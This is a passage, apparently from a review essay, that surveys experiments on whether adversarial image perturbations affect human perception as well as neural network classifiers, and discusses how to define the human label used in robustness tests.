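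Automatic quality measures did worse. A ranking that combined eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, while people put it last. Of 15 measures that compare a picture with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS, even the best rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings of single pictures. This is further evidence against using a perceptual metric to judge what people can see.

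If a model supplies the label itself and shares a mistake with the model under test, the tester counts the picture as correct. The test then misses the errors that models have in common, which are among the ones most worth finding. A model can still pick out the pictures that probably need human attention, provided that people also label a random sample of the rest.

### Brief glimpses of strong perturbations

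The argument from small perturbations assumes that people ignore them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) first tested this directly, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They perturbed each picture to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32 levels out of 255, which is large enough to notice. In each trial, one of 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further processing, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

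The researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, to separate the effect of the perturbation's content from the damage it does to the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that people made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. In a later version of the cat and dog task with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation the right way up and 8.9% with it upside down.

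So strong perturbations do affect people. But we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the perturbation made a cat look like a dog or merely covered the parts that identify a cat, because the same perturbation turned upside down would cover different parts. The perturbation is also eight times the usual ImageNet radius, so the result provides almost no evidence about the claim about small perturbations.

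### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 synthetic patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, participants saw two labels and guessed which was the network's. The other label came at random from the labels of the remaining patterns. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

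The result held up in harder versions. When the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the blob, 91% of people still beat chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen and the question was "What is this?", 90% beat chance. But chance with 48 labels is about 2%, so a person can beat it and still choose a different label from the machine's on most pictures. When people were asked to guess the machine's label from all 48, the correct label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% by chance.

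In their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features like colour, helped by the short list of answers. Over five experiments, they varied the pictures, the alternatives, the attack and the network's training data. Agreement between people and the network depended on all of these factors, and fell to near chance once they were controlled. It was especially rare when the wrong answers also shared the picture's obvious features.

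The reply seems right about what the experiments measure. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob has noticed a resemblance, but would probably choose "none" if the list offered it. The network still puts the blob in a category where people would not. The original study does show that the network's errors are less arbitrary than they look, since people can often see what caused them. It provides little evidence about whether small perturbations affect people. One experiment did use perturbed digits, but it asked people which digit the network had classified each image as and excluded the original digit, so they could not answer that nothing had changed.

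### Two perturbations of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations of the sizes used in robustness tests, from 2 to 16 levels, affect people's judgments. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given category.

In their most careful experiment, both versions came from the same photograph of something that was neither a cat nor a truck, such as an omelette. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which picture looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others. A person who always chose the sharper or less damaged picture would pick the same one for both questions and score 50% overall.

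On average, people made the choice that the networks predicted about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This bias grew with the size of the perturbation, and was reliable even at 2 levels. At that size, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decided some choices and a coin toss decided the rest, the perturbation would decide about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

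Small perturbations therefore do affect people, but they rarely change the labels people give. A perturbed omelette can look very slightly more cat-like than another version of the same picture without being mistaken for a cat. Participants who classified a single picture made few errors even at 16 levels.

The result suggests that a model that fails a robustness test on these perturbations is giving far too much weight to something people also respond to, though very faintly, rather than relying on something that plays no part in human vision. This may not be true of every attack, because the researchers designed their perturbations to fool six networks together and to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or moved, which favours patterns with some visible structure.

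### Perturbations made with robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects by using a different network to make the perturbations. They attacked four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained. They then showed the perturbed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

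Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When perturbations of size up to 30 came from a network trained at an L2 radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Exposure times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Blending the photograph towards a real picture of the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect, so blending alone is a weak test of whether a radius is small enough to leave human judgments unchanged.

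An L2 change of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and the researchers estimate that random noise of that size doesn't change people's answers. But it is much larger than the usual ImageNet test allows. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, a change of 30 is about 20/255 per value. The usual test limits each value's change to 4/255, which keeps the L2 distance below about 6.1, so the 90% figure isn't direct evidence about that test. The best evidence at a commonly used radius is still Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels.

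Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes" and describe them as bugs in human vision, which is more than their data support. If a photograph of a dog has been changed so that most people see a crab however long they look, then the human label is "crab", and a model that labels it "crab" agrees with them. In that case, the experiment found places where the human boundary passes close to an ordinary photograph, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits. Calling these places bugs would require showing that people change their minds when they look longer, and 800 milliseconds is too short to settle that.

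People needed a perturbation roughly twice as strong as a second robust network did for the same effect, so robust networks match people well but incompletely. Later work, such as *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), studies brain activity rather than people's answers. Reznik and colleagues point out that such effects need only a partial match between network and brain, and don't show that the two place the boundaries between picture categories in the same places.

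### Is the human concept a fixed standard?

Elsayed and colleagues point out that if adversarial examples were defined as departures from human judgment, they could never fool people, because whatever people said would be correct. They therefore treat the label of the unaltered photograph as the truth and assume that the perturbation is too small to change it. In effect, they check the answers people give in a hurry against the answers people would give with more time.

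The human label h(x) therefore stands for the answer people give to a particular question, given particular options and a particular amount of time. Changing any of these can change the answer. Ollikka and colleagues' participants recognised far more objects in unusual poses when they had unlimited time. When Dujmović and colleagues changed the answer options and the pictures, their participants' agreement with a network nearly disappeared. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants could say which of two pictures of omelettes was more like a cat, though they would have called neither a cat.

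Testers can best measure a concept by giving people unlimited viewing time, letting them name the picture in their own words and allowing "none" as an answer, because these conditions leave the least room for slips and prompted guesses. Testers therefore aren't free to pick whichever human answer suits their argument. For most clear photographs the choice hardly matters, because people will call a cat a "cat" under any reasonable conditions, and a model's label of "truck" conflicts with all of those answers. When the label changes with viewing time or wording, as with the ambiguous digits that divided Wei and colleagues' participants, a tester can report how the answers were distributed and check whether the model is uncertain about the same pictures.
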